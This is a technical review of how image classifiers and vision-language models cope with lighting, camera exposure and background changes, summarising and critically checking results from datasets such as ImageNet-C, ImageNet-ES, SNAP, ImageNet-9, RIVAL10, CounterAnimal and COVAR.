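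Adjusting the brightness of an image file cannot restore detail that the camera failed to record. If the highlight on a mug was too bright for the sensor, the camera stored 255 across the whole patch, and darkening the file by one stop turns the patch a flat grey of about 188. A real photograph taken one stop darker might show the glaze or the maker's mark there. Adjusting brightness also cannot move a shadow, because that requires knowing the shape of the mug and the position of the lamp.

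### Brightness edits: ImageNet-C and a 24-level test

The best-known brightness edits are among the 15 types of damage in ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. Its brightness test brightens every pixel by the same amount, and its contrast test moves every pixel towards the picture's average. Both edits shrink the ratio of light between neighbouring surfaces, much as fog does, whereas dimming or brightening a lamp preserves that ratio. The 9.1% that D'Amour and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 with changed contrast therefore applies to washed-out pictures, not to poor light.

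In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead multiplied the stored pixel values of 50,000 ImageNet pictures by factors from 0.5 to 2.9, cutting off anything above 255. This gave 24 further versions of each picture. They tested six CNNs, all designed before 2020. The equivalent stops in this table are rough conversions using the sRGB formula.

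| Values multiplied by | Equivalent change of light | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 stops darker | 80.0% | 72.2% | 58.3% |
| 1 | none | 85.8% | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.3 stops brighter | 80.6% | 72.8% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 2 stops brighter | 71.6% | 66.5% | 48.6% |
| 2.9 | 3 stops brighter | 53.9% | 53.0% | 28.5% |

GoogLeNet's gap behind ResNet-50 shrinks from ten points on ordinary pictures to less than one point on the brightest ones, so the ranking on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to which network does better on the brightest. ResNet-50 did better across the brightness range when its training included AugMix, a method that blends several altered copies of each training picture.

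The accuracies are suspiciously high. ResNet-50 scores almost 86% on the unedited pictures, compared with its usual 76% or so on ImageNet's test photographs. Hu and colleagues probably drew their sample from pictures the networks had trained on. That would inflate every accuracy in the table and could also make the networks look more robust than they are on new pictures.

Brightening lowered accuracy much more than darkening. Doubling the stored values lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 14 points, while halving them lowered it by about six, though both edits amount to roughly two stops. Clipping explains the difference well. When the values double, every pixel at 128 or above becomes pure white, and at a factor of 2.9 so does every pixel at 88 or above. Hu and colleagues write that the visual information in the images hardly changes, which is hard to accept for the brightest versions.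 Halving keeps nearly all the distinctions between pixels and adds no noise, so the edited picture is cleaner than a dark photograph would usually be.

### ImageNet-ES: rephotographing pictures on a screen

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes on a large screen in a blacked-out room and photographed the screen repeatedly, with two ceiling lamps on or off. For each state of the lamps, they shot half of the pictures at 64 combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, and the other half, which formed the test set, at 27. They also took five shots of every picture in automatic mode for each state of the lamps. The dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images.

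The table shows some of their test-set results. "Best setting" is the manual setting with the highest accuracy, which they picked after seeing the results on the same images.

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (small CNN) | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
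| SwinV2-B (vision transformer) | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h (CLIP-type) | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g (vision transformer) | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50 lost only six points when classifying photographs of a screen taken at its best camera setting, so most of the loss at other settings comes from the exposure. Camera settings can matter more than the choice of model. EfficientNet-B0, with about five million weights, did better at its best setting than OpenCLIP-h, with 632 million, did in automatic mode.

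Automatic exposure did badly, and the three weaker models in the table did worse with it than with the average manual setting. Baek and colleagues suggest that cameras choose settings that look good to people, and that classifiers need different ones. They found that pictures taken at the best settings for classifiers were sometimes so pale that a person would struggle to make out the subject. Another possible explanation is the set-up, since a light meter pointed at a glowing screen in a dark room may respond to the darkness around the screen and overexpose the picture on it. In a later experiment with real objects on a plain table, which are easier for a camera to expose correctly, classifiers did best close to the automatic exposure.

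Camera settings affected accuracy more than the lamps did. In automatic mode, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the model. At particular manual settings, the difference reached 18.2 points. For ResNet-50's five best settings, however, accuracy was 79.0% with the lamps on and 78.5% with them off, and for its five worst it was 4.5% and 6.2%. The photos show images on a screen, which supplies its own light, so the lamps mostly add glare. They don't cast a displayed dog's shadow or change the shading on its fur. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing a screen may miss how light interacts with solid objects. Their dataset therefore provides good evidence about the effects of camera settings but little about the effects of lamps.

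Baek and colleagues also tested how far results on edited images carry over to photographs. They trained ResNet-50 further on different kinds of altered pictures, then tested it on the edited images in ImageNet-C and the photographs in ImageNet-ES. Adding two strong editing methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, to milder edits raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. The 1.3-point fall may be due to chance in a single training run, but the gain of nearly six points on edited images plainly didn't transfer to photographs.

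Replacing half of the training pictures with rephotographed ones raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8% without any digital edits. Some of that gain may be specific to the set-up, because the training and test photographs came from the same camera and screen. But accuracy on ImageNet-C also rose slightly, from 51.0% to 51.8%.

Baek and colleagues tested whether five methods that score how familiar an image is to a classifier could flag photographs too badly exposed to trust. The two newest, ViM and ASH, were the worst at separating the photographs the classifier would get right from those it would get wrong. ViM did very well at detecting unfamiliar kinds of object, which it was designed to do, but it accepted many badly exposed pictures of familiar ones. The oldest method, which uses the classifier's highest class probability, was among the more reliable.

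### SNAP: real objects at measured light levels

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, photographed solid objects after observing that training collections contain few badly exposed pictures. Among the images with usable camera records in 13 large collections, 72% were taken in some automatic mode, and most had the exposure of a well-lit room or a bright day outdoors. Only 3.3% of the images had such records, so the rest could differ. A classifier trained on these collections is trained on few very dark or very bright photographs.

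For their own dataset, the researchers put objects on a table covered in grey cloth in a blacked-out room, with an LED panel on either side and a camera on a tripod. They arranged ten scenes for each of ten kinds of object, including cups, keyboards, backpacks and phones, with two to five objects of the same kind per scene. They lit each scene at 1,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day, and at 10 lux, about as bright as twilight. At each light level, they took pictures with every combination of 18 shutter speeds, seven ISO values and five apertures. After discarding pictures that were more than 95% pure black or pure white, they had 37,558 photographs.

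SNAP compares pictures across the two light levels by how many stops each photograph's exposure value, adjusted for ISO, differs from the camera's automatic choice. An offset of −1 means one stop darker than automatic, and +1 means one stop brighter. Because of the ISO adjustment, the offset describes the brightness of the finished picture, not strictly the light on the sensor. The panels never moved and the colour correction stayed fixed at each light level, so SNAP doesn't test the direction or colour of light.

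Kotseruba and Tsotsos ran 23 image classifiers on the photographs, from VGG-16 (2014) to CLIP-type models from 2023 and 2024:

| Exposure | Result |
|---|---|
| All exposures together | Two CLIP-type models about match their ImageNet accuracy, and most others score 10 to 50 points lower |
| Within two stops of automatic | All models reach their peak, and eight of the top ten match or beat their ImageNet accuracy |
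| More than two stops darker | Accuracy falls for all models, and falls further than on overly bright pictures |
| More than two stops brighter | Accuracy falls for all models |
| Five stops darker or eight stops brighter | CLIP ConvNeXt-XXL, a very large CNN trained with captions, still scores over 70% |

Every model with an average above 80% had at least 200 million weights and was trained on at least 400 million images. Architecture mattered less, since VGG-16 and a large vision transformer did about equally well when trained only on ImageNet. The larger models in this set were also trained on more varied images, so it isn't clear whether size or variety explains their advantage.

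Average accuracy on SNAP is low partly because of exposure and partly because some of its objects look different from ImageNet's. Most models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of the phones, often calling them iPods, because ImageNet's pictures of phones mostly show flip phones and phones with keyboards. Phones are one of ten categories, so a model that gets 30% of them right instead of 90% loses about six points of average accuracy at any exposure. Comparing a model's accuracy at different exposures is therefore a better way to measure the effect of exposure than comparing its SNAP average with its ImageNet score.

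### Dark pictures and bright pictures

In SNAP, dark photographs were harder to classify than bright ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found with edited pictures. The editing probably contributed to this difference, because darkening a file with a program doesn't add the extra noise of a real dark photograph. The two experiments also used different images and mostly different models, which may have contributed too.

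The objects may matter as well. Laptops, keyboards, phones and remote controls are often black. Suppose a correctly exposed picture shows a keyboard that reflects 4% of the light on grey cloth that reflects 18%. Overexposing the picture by about two and a half stops turns the cloth white, but turning the keyboard white takes more than four and a half. Between those exposures, the picture shows a dark keyboard on a blank background, which is not difficult to classify. White mugs on a black cloth might well have given a different result.

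Discarding photographs also affects the results at the extreme exposures. A picture taken eight stops too bright was kept only if at least 5% of its pixels weren't pure white, so the brightest group probably contains mainly the scenes with the darkest objects. CLIP ConvNeXt-XXL's figure of over 70% applies to those scenes, and it would probably be lower if the group included all 100 scenes.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested 16 object detectors, programs that must also mark where each object is, on the same photographs. Unlike the classifiers, the detectors did worse on overly bright pictures than on dark ones. Whether overexposure or underexposure causes more errors therefore depends on the task as well as the pictures, and a tester should include both kinds of picture.

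### People and vision-language models

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also asked 43 people and 13 open vision-language models to name the kind of object in a picture or to count the objects. Each person saw 200 photographs on a calibrated monitor in a dark room, each shown for 200 milliseconds and followed by a masking image. These results compare people only with the vision-language models, since the 23 classifiers can't answer counting questions.

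| | Average over all exposures | Best exposure |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 89% |
| Best vision-language models | 77%, 74% and 68% | 80%, 78% and 77% |

Qwen2-VL-7B, from 2024, was the best model on average and beat people by 11 points. But when each was at its best exposure, people were nine points ahead of the strongest model. People lost most of their accuracy on the dark pictures. Below an offset of −3, they saw an almost black screen and could only guess. On overly bright pictures, they stayed accurate and did better than nearly all the models. The models lead on average because SNAP contains so many dark photographs, and a test set with the exposures of an ordinary photo album would have favoured people.

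Models receive pixel values directly, which helps explain their advantage over people on dark images. On the plain sRGB scale, a mid-grey surface has a stored value of about 118, and five stops less light reduces this to about 17. On a monitor, values of 17 and 12 both look nearly black to a person, but the difference is still present in the model's input. Letting people brighten the pictures, or look for longer than a fifth of a second, would probably have narrowed the gap.

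The scoring also lowers the models' results a little. An answer had to be correct and in the requested format, so a model that gave the right number inside a long explanation got no credit. When people and models chose the kind of object from a list, which leaves less room for such errors, four of the models scored higher than people did at their best exposure (98.3%). The human lead at good exposures therefore comes mostly from counting and open-ended answers, and isn't evidence that people are better at recognising well-lit objects.

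### Inconsistent answers to nearly identical pictures

Many of SNAP's photographs look the same although the camera settings differ, since a longer shutter time can make up for a smaller aperture or a lower ISO. Kotseruba and Tsotsos used these photographs to check whether models give consistent answers. They grouped photographs of the same scene with the same offset, then divided the standard deviation of a model's scores in each group by the mean. Their measure, parameter sensitivity, is the percentage of groups in which this ratio is above 1. It exceeded 20% for some classifiers and was close to 10% even for the top five.

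The measure works oddly when each answer is simply right or wrong. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and p is the share of right answers in a group, then μ = p and σ = √(p(1 − p)), so

σ/μ = √((1 − p)/p)

This is above 1 only when p is below one half. A group therefore counts as sensitive only if the model gets most of it wrong. For a group of 20 photographs, the results look like this:

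| Right answers | σ/μ | Counted as sensitive | Pairs with one right and one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | no | 0% |
| 18 | 0.33 | no | 19% |
| 11 | 0.90 | no | 52% |
| 9 | 1.11 | yes | 52% |
| 2 | 3.00 | yes | 19% |
| 0 | undefined | no | 0% |

The last column gives the share of all possible pairs of photographs in which the model gets one right and the other wrong. A model with 11 right answers out of 20 is as inconsistent as a model with nine, but only the model with nine registers. A model with 18 right answers doesn't register either, even though it fails on two pictures that look just like the rest.

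The main finding holds despite this problem. Every group counted as sensitive contains both right and wrong answers, so the top five models were inconsistent on at least the reported share of groups, and very probably on more. Comparisons between models are less reliable. A more accurate model has fewer groups with accuracy below one half, so its sensitivity tends to fall even if its answers are no steadier. A very weak model can also look steady, because groups in which it gets everything wrong are not counted. The share of mismatched pairs avoids both problems. Comparing labels would be better still, since a model that answers "bucket" for one photograph of a cup and "vase" for the next is inconsistent even though both answers are wrong.

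The photographs in a group are also less alike than they appear. A picture at ISO 6400 has far more noise than one at ISO 100, and a wide aperture blurs more of the scene in front of and behind the point of focus. If the lux figures are exact, the twilight pictures in each group are also about 0.6 stops darker than the others. Going from 1,000 to 10 lux reduces the light by 6.6 stops, but the starting points Kotseruba and Tsotsos chose for the two light levels are only six stops apart.

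A tester could find out which of these differences matters by changing two camera settings together so that the image stays equally bright. If nothing in the scene moves, raising the ISO and shortening the shutter time mainly changes the noise. Opening the aperture and shortening the shutter time mainly changes how much of the scene is in focus. Two shots at identical settings would give a baseline, since noise varies from shot to shot and might change a few predictions on its own.

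### Moving the light

None of these experiments moves a light source. Renderers can do so easily, and *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a simulated test for robots, has separate controls for light colour, light direction, highlights and shadows. For real photographs, a generative model can instead redraw the picture under new light.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, used such a model to add three simulated lights to 300 everyday photographs. They tested four CLIP-type classifiers on the relit photographs, with 80 class names to choose from. In one condition, the lights' position, strength and spread were random. In another, a search program adjusted them over many rounds to find the lighting that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the right class.

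| Model | Original photographs | Random lights | Lights found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |

The largest model, EVA-CLIP, lost the least. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with more weights may be somewhat more resilient, but Meta-CLIP and OpenAI CLIP are the same size and lost quite different amounts, so size can't be the whole explanation.

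The last column shows the worst case. The search could try thousands of lightings for each photograph, and a classifier that fails under one of them may be right under nearly all the rest. This figure is useful when an opponent might choose the lighting, but the results for random lighting are a better guide to how a classifier would perform with a camera in an ordinary kitchen.

Even the random column probably overstates the effect of light. GPT-4o rated how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale, giving the originals 3.65 and the randomly relit pictures between 2.24 and 2.56. The redrawing evidently did more than add light, and the comparison has no control edit to measure the effect of redrawing alone. The control edits of Prabhu and colleagues did almost no harm, but they came from a different program. The search makes the problem worse because it favors any picture that causes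 a mistake, including one in which the program has spoiled the object.

The relit pictures also affected vision-language models that were not used in the search. LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, answered 68% of questions correctly with the original photographs, 59% with random lights and 48% with the lights from the search. A follow-up, *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), studies lighting that someone could set up in a real scene, which removes the doubt about redrawing.

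Testers who only want to know how moving an ordinary lamp affects predictions can use existing photographs. *Dior* (2026), which presents a relighting program, uses a collection called ReNe to evaluate such programs. In ReNe, the scene stays fixed and only the position of a white light changes. A tester could also run a classifier on these photographs and count how many answers change as the light moves.

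Training on artificially relit pictures makes models less sensitive to light, though *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) notes that they still fall short of human vision. The paper instead trains a model to represent a scene's lighting explicitly, as well as its content. This approach follows theories that people recognise objects partly by estimating the light that falls on them.

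### Apples and milling tools

Lighting also changes from moment to moment, which single photographs don't capture. Park, Pal and Mok (2026), in *Understanding Image2Video Domain Shift in Food Segmentation*, consider a system that outlines and counts apples in a video. If a moving reflection makes an apple's outline disappear for a few frames, the system may treat the apple as a new one when the outline returns and count it twice. The count could therefore be badly wrong even if the outlines are accurate in almost every frame.

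The argument is plausible, but Park and colleagues don't provide evidence for it. Their paper gives its figures under the heading "Expected Results" and describes trends they anticipate. The cooking videos they chose would also make it hard to attribute changes in the predictions to lighting, because the apples move, pass behind hands and change their angle to the camera at the same time. Filming a still bowl of apples while someone moves a lamp would test the idea directly.

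In *Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start*, Madavath, Aubeeluck and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify milling tools using clean pictures from manufacturers' catalogues, then tested them on photographs taken in a factory setting. On those photographs, the models kept less than half of the accuracy they had gained from training. Converting the pictures to greyscale helped most, raising the score by 0.22, twice as much as limiting the candidates to the tools on the order sheet. One possible reason is that greyscale removes most of the colour cast from coloured light. But it also removes the colour of the workbench and differences between cameras, so measuring how much of the gain came from the light would require photographs of the same tools on the same bench under different lamps.

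## How much do classifiers rely on the background?

In Waterbirds, the researchers built the link between background and class into the training images. Objects in ordinary photographs also tend to appear against certain backgrounds, though the link is weaker. The experiments in this section measure how much classifiers rely on it.

### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Their test set, ImageNet-9, has 450 pictures per class and comes in eight versions.

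| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with a repeated strip of the background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random picture of a random class |
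| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random picture of the next class on the list |

Many ImageNet pictures come with a rectangle that marks the object's position. To make Only-BG-T, a program takes the largest strip of picture outside the rectangle, repeats it to the size of a whole frame, and covers the object with the part that falls inside the rectangle. Xiao and colleagues avoided programs that invent a plausible filling, because a program that had learned that insects sit on flowers might paint an insect back in. The pasted versions need the object's exact outline, which an algorithm called GrabCut estimates from the rectangle. The researchers then checked the test pictures by hand and removed bad outlines, outlines that kept much of the old background, and "background" pictures that still contained a second dog.

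Their main measure is the background gap:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

The table gives results for some of their models, all of them CNNs.

| Model | Original | Background only (Only-BG-T) | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, trained on ImageNet | 91.0% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, trained on ImageNet | 95.6% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
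| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on the nine classes | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| AlexNet, trained on the nine classes | 86.7% | 41.5% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |

The results for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 show why Mixed-Same is the right control. The model's accuracy is 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original photographs, but 13.9 of those points are already lost on Mixed-Same, where the new background still matches the object's class. Both Mixed versions have rough edges and traces of the old background from cutting and pasting, so only the remaining six points measure the effect of changing the background's class. Using the original photographs as the baseline would make that effect look more than three times as large.

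The gap may slightly understate how much a wrong background lowers accuracy. If the random class in Mixed-Rand can be any of the nine, one object in nine gets a background from its own class. Using only backgrounds from other classes would then make the gap about an eighth larger.

Classifiers can also learn a lot from the background alone. Networks trained on the nine classes got 42% to 46% of the Only-BG-T pictures right, compared with 11% for guessing. The ImageNet-trained networks got 12% to 21%. The scoring may explain some of that difference, since an ImageNet network can also answer with one of the 630 classes outside the nine groups, such as "lakeside", which presumably counts as wrong. The ImageNet-trained networks also had smaller background gaps, which Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by 2.3 points, and training on more pictures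 hardly changed it.

Among the ImageNet-trained networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more accurate on backgrounds alone. They also tended to have a smaller background gap, meaning that they were less easily misled by the background. The ability to use information in the background is therefore separate from the ability to avoid being misled by it.

### Required backgrounds and the worst backgrounds

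Xiao and colleagues report that networks trained on ImageNet-9's original pictures need the background to classify about 35% of the test images. They count an image if the network labels the original correctly but fails on the Mixed-Rand version. Some of those failures must come from cutting and pasting, and others from a new background that suggests the wrong class, so 35% is an upper estimate of how many images need their own background.

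They also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the classifier answer with the background's class. Most backgrounds do much less harm. The most misleading insect background made the classifier answer "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects, but most insect backgrounds did so far less often. With backgrounds picked at random, a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes was right on three quarters of the pictures. The 87.5% figure would matter to someone who expects an opponent to choose the scene, or who runs a classifier on so many scenes that the rare bad ones are bound to turn up.

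Training can remove most of a classifier's dependence on the background. A network trained on Mixed-Rand pictures, in which the background is unrelated to the class, was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand than a network trained on the originals, and 22.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Next. It scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone, but it was less accurate on the original photographs.

Newer models do better on the same pictures. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, report 91.9% on Mixed-Rand for a large CLIP-type vision transformer and 81.1% for a CLIP-type ResNet-50. They give no Mixed-Same figures, but accuracy there can't exceed 100%, so the transformer's background gap is at most 8.1 points. They also cut out each object and classified the pieces separately. This helped only when they used the true label to pick the right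 piece, which raised the transformer's accuracy to 95.2%. When a program picked the piece without the label, accuracy was 88.6%, lower than for the whole picture.

### RIVAL10: noise on the object or on the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) kept every background but added random noise to it. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, such as bird, car and ship. Paid workers outlined the object in each picture, so the researchers could add noise to only the object or only the background. They retrained just the last layer of each model on the ten classes, and all the models then scored above 90% on clean pictures. They tested each model on about 5,000 pictures at seven noise levels, with ten random draws per level.

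Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the mean of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The RFS ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest difference possible for a given mean accuracy, which puts models that tolerate noise well and models that tolerate it badly on one scale. Suppose a model scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object. The mean is 80%, so the two accuracies can't differ by more than 40 points (100% and 60%), and the RFS is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. For a model that scores 70% and 50%, the same 20-point difference gives 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.

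Most models were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest values. Moayeri and colleagues found this surprising, since earlier work had linked reliance on the background with vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which this training guards against. The result fits those on ImageNet-9, where adversarial training did not narrow the background gap. Adversarial training also raises shape bias considerably, so the result is another reason not to take a high shape bias as a sign that a network attends to the object.

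Training without class labels also tended to lower RFS, whether the model learned to match pictures with captions or with altered copies of the same pictures. Transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise grew stronger, while the ResNets hardly changed.

Noise hides the background but also adds a new pattern, so a low RFS could mean that a model relies on the background or that noise anywhere in the image disrupts its predictions. The size of the region could also affect the score, because equal noise per pixel adds more total noise to a large background. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with the total noise held equal and got similar results.

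The class also matters a great deal. Classification of ships and birds was often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the object, whichever model was tested. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) gives more extreme examples, such as loggerhead turtles, where noise on the spurious background region cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 97% to 23% and a vision transformer's from 77% to 46%. Each example covers a single class, and the turtle percentages are consistent with a set of just 65 pictures. But the pattern holds more widely. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the pictures in each class by how strongly they show its spurious features, then compared accuracy at the two ends of the ranking for 89 models. Classes with a large difference for one model tended to have a large difference for others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.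 A background test on turtles is therefore more useful to someone who needs a turtle classifier than any model's average across classes.

### Spurious ImageNet: features that trigger a class alone

A classifier that loses accuracy on a new background might only be missing some helpful evidence. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) looked for a worse problem, which they call harmful spurious features. These make the classifier predict a class when the object isn't in the picture.

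To find candidates across all of ImageNet, they took a ResNet-50 with adversarial training and split its score for each class into parts. If f_k is the score for class k, then

f_k(x) = α_1(x) + α_2(x) + … + constant

where each α measures one way in which the training pictures of that class differ from one another. For "hummingbird", one of these components tracks the presence of a bird feeder. For each important component, a program starts from a plain grey image and alters it to make that component as large as possible. A person then looks at the result beside the five training photographs in which the component is strongest, with heat maps that show where in each picture it responds. If the generated image mainly shows a feeder, the training photographs all contain one, and the heat maps are mostly off the bird, the person marks the component as spurious. This took about 45 seconds per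 class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person had checked the list, it contained 322 spurious features in 230 of the 1,000 classes.

The researchers then looked for real photographs that contained the feature without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car", eucalyptus leaves as "koala" and jets of water as "fireboat". Some of the pictures contained an object from another ImageNet class, such as bees on a feeder, which were also labelled "hummingbird".

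The feeder is clearly visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and partly visible in another 15%. This link is much weaker than the one between bird and background in Waterbirds, but it can still mislead a classifier, perhaps because feeders appear with almost nothing else in ImageNet. Ordinary test accuracy won't reveal the problem, since the feeders in ImageNet's test photographs also appear with hummingbirds.

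The example photographs demonstrate that the failure exists, but they can't show how often it occurs, because the researchers searched for them with the same components they wanted to check. The decomposition also suggests a repair. It removes the positive contributions of the spurious components, a set S_k for each class, and leaves the rest of the score alone:

new f_k(x) = f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0), summed over the components l in S_k

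Neuhaus and colleagues report that this reduced the dependence on harmful features with a negligible effect on test accuracy, and that it also worked on other ImageNet classifiers without retraining. If the classifiers had needed the feeder to recognise hummingbirds, removing its contribution should have lowered accuracy more.

CLIP-type models seem less prone to this failure. *From What to How* (2025) tested several of them on 50 of these features and on others found by its own method, and measured how well the scores separated true pictures of a class from the distractors. The CLIP-type models separated them better than ordinary linear classifiers did, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The CLIP-type models had more trouble with writing in the picture and with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.

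### CounterAnimal and the selection of hard backgrounds

Background tests built around ImageNet classifiers may overstate the robustness of CLIP-type models, which were trained on different images and may have learned to rely on different cues. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore built CounterAnimal, a test for CLIP-type models. It contains photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes, taken from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. The common group shows each animal against a usual background, such as a polar bear on snow, and the counter group shows it against a plausible but less usual one, such as a polar bear on dirt.

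CLIP-type models did clearly worse on the counter group. Rubinstein and colleagues tested a large one, AlphaCLIP, which scored 79.0% on the common group and 62.0% on the counter group. Wang and colleagues found that the unusual backgrounds had only a limited effect on models trained on ImageNet, and concluded that learning from captions gives no extra protection against spurious features. Larger models and better training data did help.

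The comparison with ImageNet models is less convincing than the drop itself. According to *Concept Regions Matter*, the two groups were separated by CLIP's accuracy. Backgrounds picked because CLIP does badly on them will make it look worse than a model whose results weren't used to pick them, just as the older test sets favoured CLIP over ImageNet models. A fair comparison needs backgrounds chosen without looking at the results of either.

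It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background. The photographs are not paired, so the polar bears on dirt are different bears from those on snow, and may be further away or half hidden. Rubinstein and colleagues checked this by cutting out the animals, placing them on plain grey and enlarging them to fill the frame. For one large CLIP-type model, the difference between the groups fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. It should have vanished if the background had caused all of it, so more than half seems to come from harder photographs of the animals themselves. The background may account for less than the other 6.5 points, because enlarging the animals also removed any difference in their size.

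*Concept Regions Matter* uses a different method and arrives at a lower figure. A smaller CLIP-type model, ViT-B/16, misclassified 32.1% of the pictures in the common group and 46.6% in the counter group. The paper attributes only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors to the background, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all pictures in the respective groups. By this estimate, the background explains 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rates.

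### COVAR and region-based explanations

The second figure depends on how *Concept Regions Matter* decides that the background caused an error. A CLIP-type vision transformer turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, and the method sorts the patches into clusters with similar numbers, so that the water around a bird might form one cluster and its body another. It then blocks the model from drawing on one cluster at a time. If s is the similarity between the whole picture and the class name, and s_k the similarity with cluster k blocked, the importance of the cluster is

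w_k = (s − s_k) / Σ_j (s − s_j)

The result is a saliency map, which marks the image regions that influenced the answer. The researchers computed it for the wrong class the model had chosen and compared it with outlines of the object and the background. If the map fell on the background, they called the error background-driven. If it fell on the object, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the right and wrong classes look alike, and counted confusions such as that between chimpanzee and siamang as fine-grained errors.

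This saliency map has good support for a method of its kind. When the researchers deleted the pixels it ranked highest, the model's accuracy fell faster than with any rival method they compared. But a map can only mark things that are in the picture. Suppose that snow normally changes the model's answer from "brown bear" to "polar bear", and that a polar bear is photographed on dirt. The model answers "brown bear" from the animal's shape. The map for "brown bear" will fall on the animal, and the method will record a fine-grained error, even though the model would have classified the same bear correctly on snow. The map detects backgrounds that misled the model, while Rubinstein and colleagues' cut-outs also register the loss of backgrounds that would have helped. This difference could explain much of the gap between 1.4 and 6.5 points, though the two estimates also come from different models.

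The same paper introduces COVAR, a test set that changes the background of each picture under tighter control. The researchers took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used Emu2, an image-editing model, to redraw each one in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track, which gave 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 further versions of each by changing features such as viewpoint and size, for a total of 396,000. They tested 18 CLIP-type models, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. The table shows results for the pictures in which only the background was meant to change. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

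| Model (training data) | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| ViT-B/32 (DataComp-1B) | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| ViT-L/14 (DataComp-1B) | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| ViT-B/32 SigLIP2 (WebLI) | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% |
| ViT-H/14, 378-pixel input (DFN-5B) | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |

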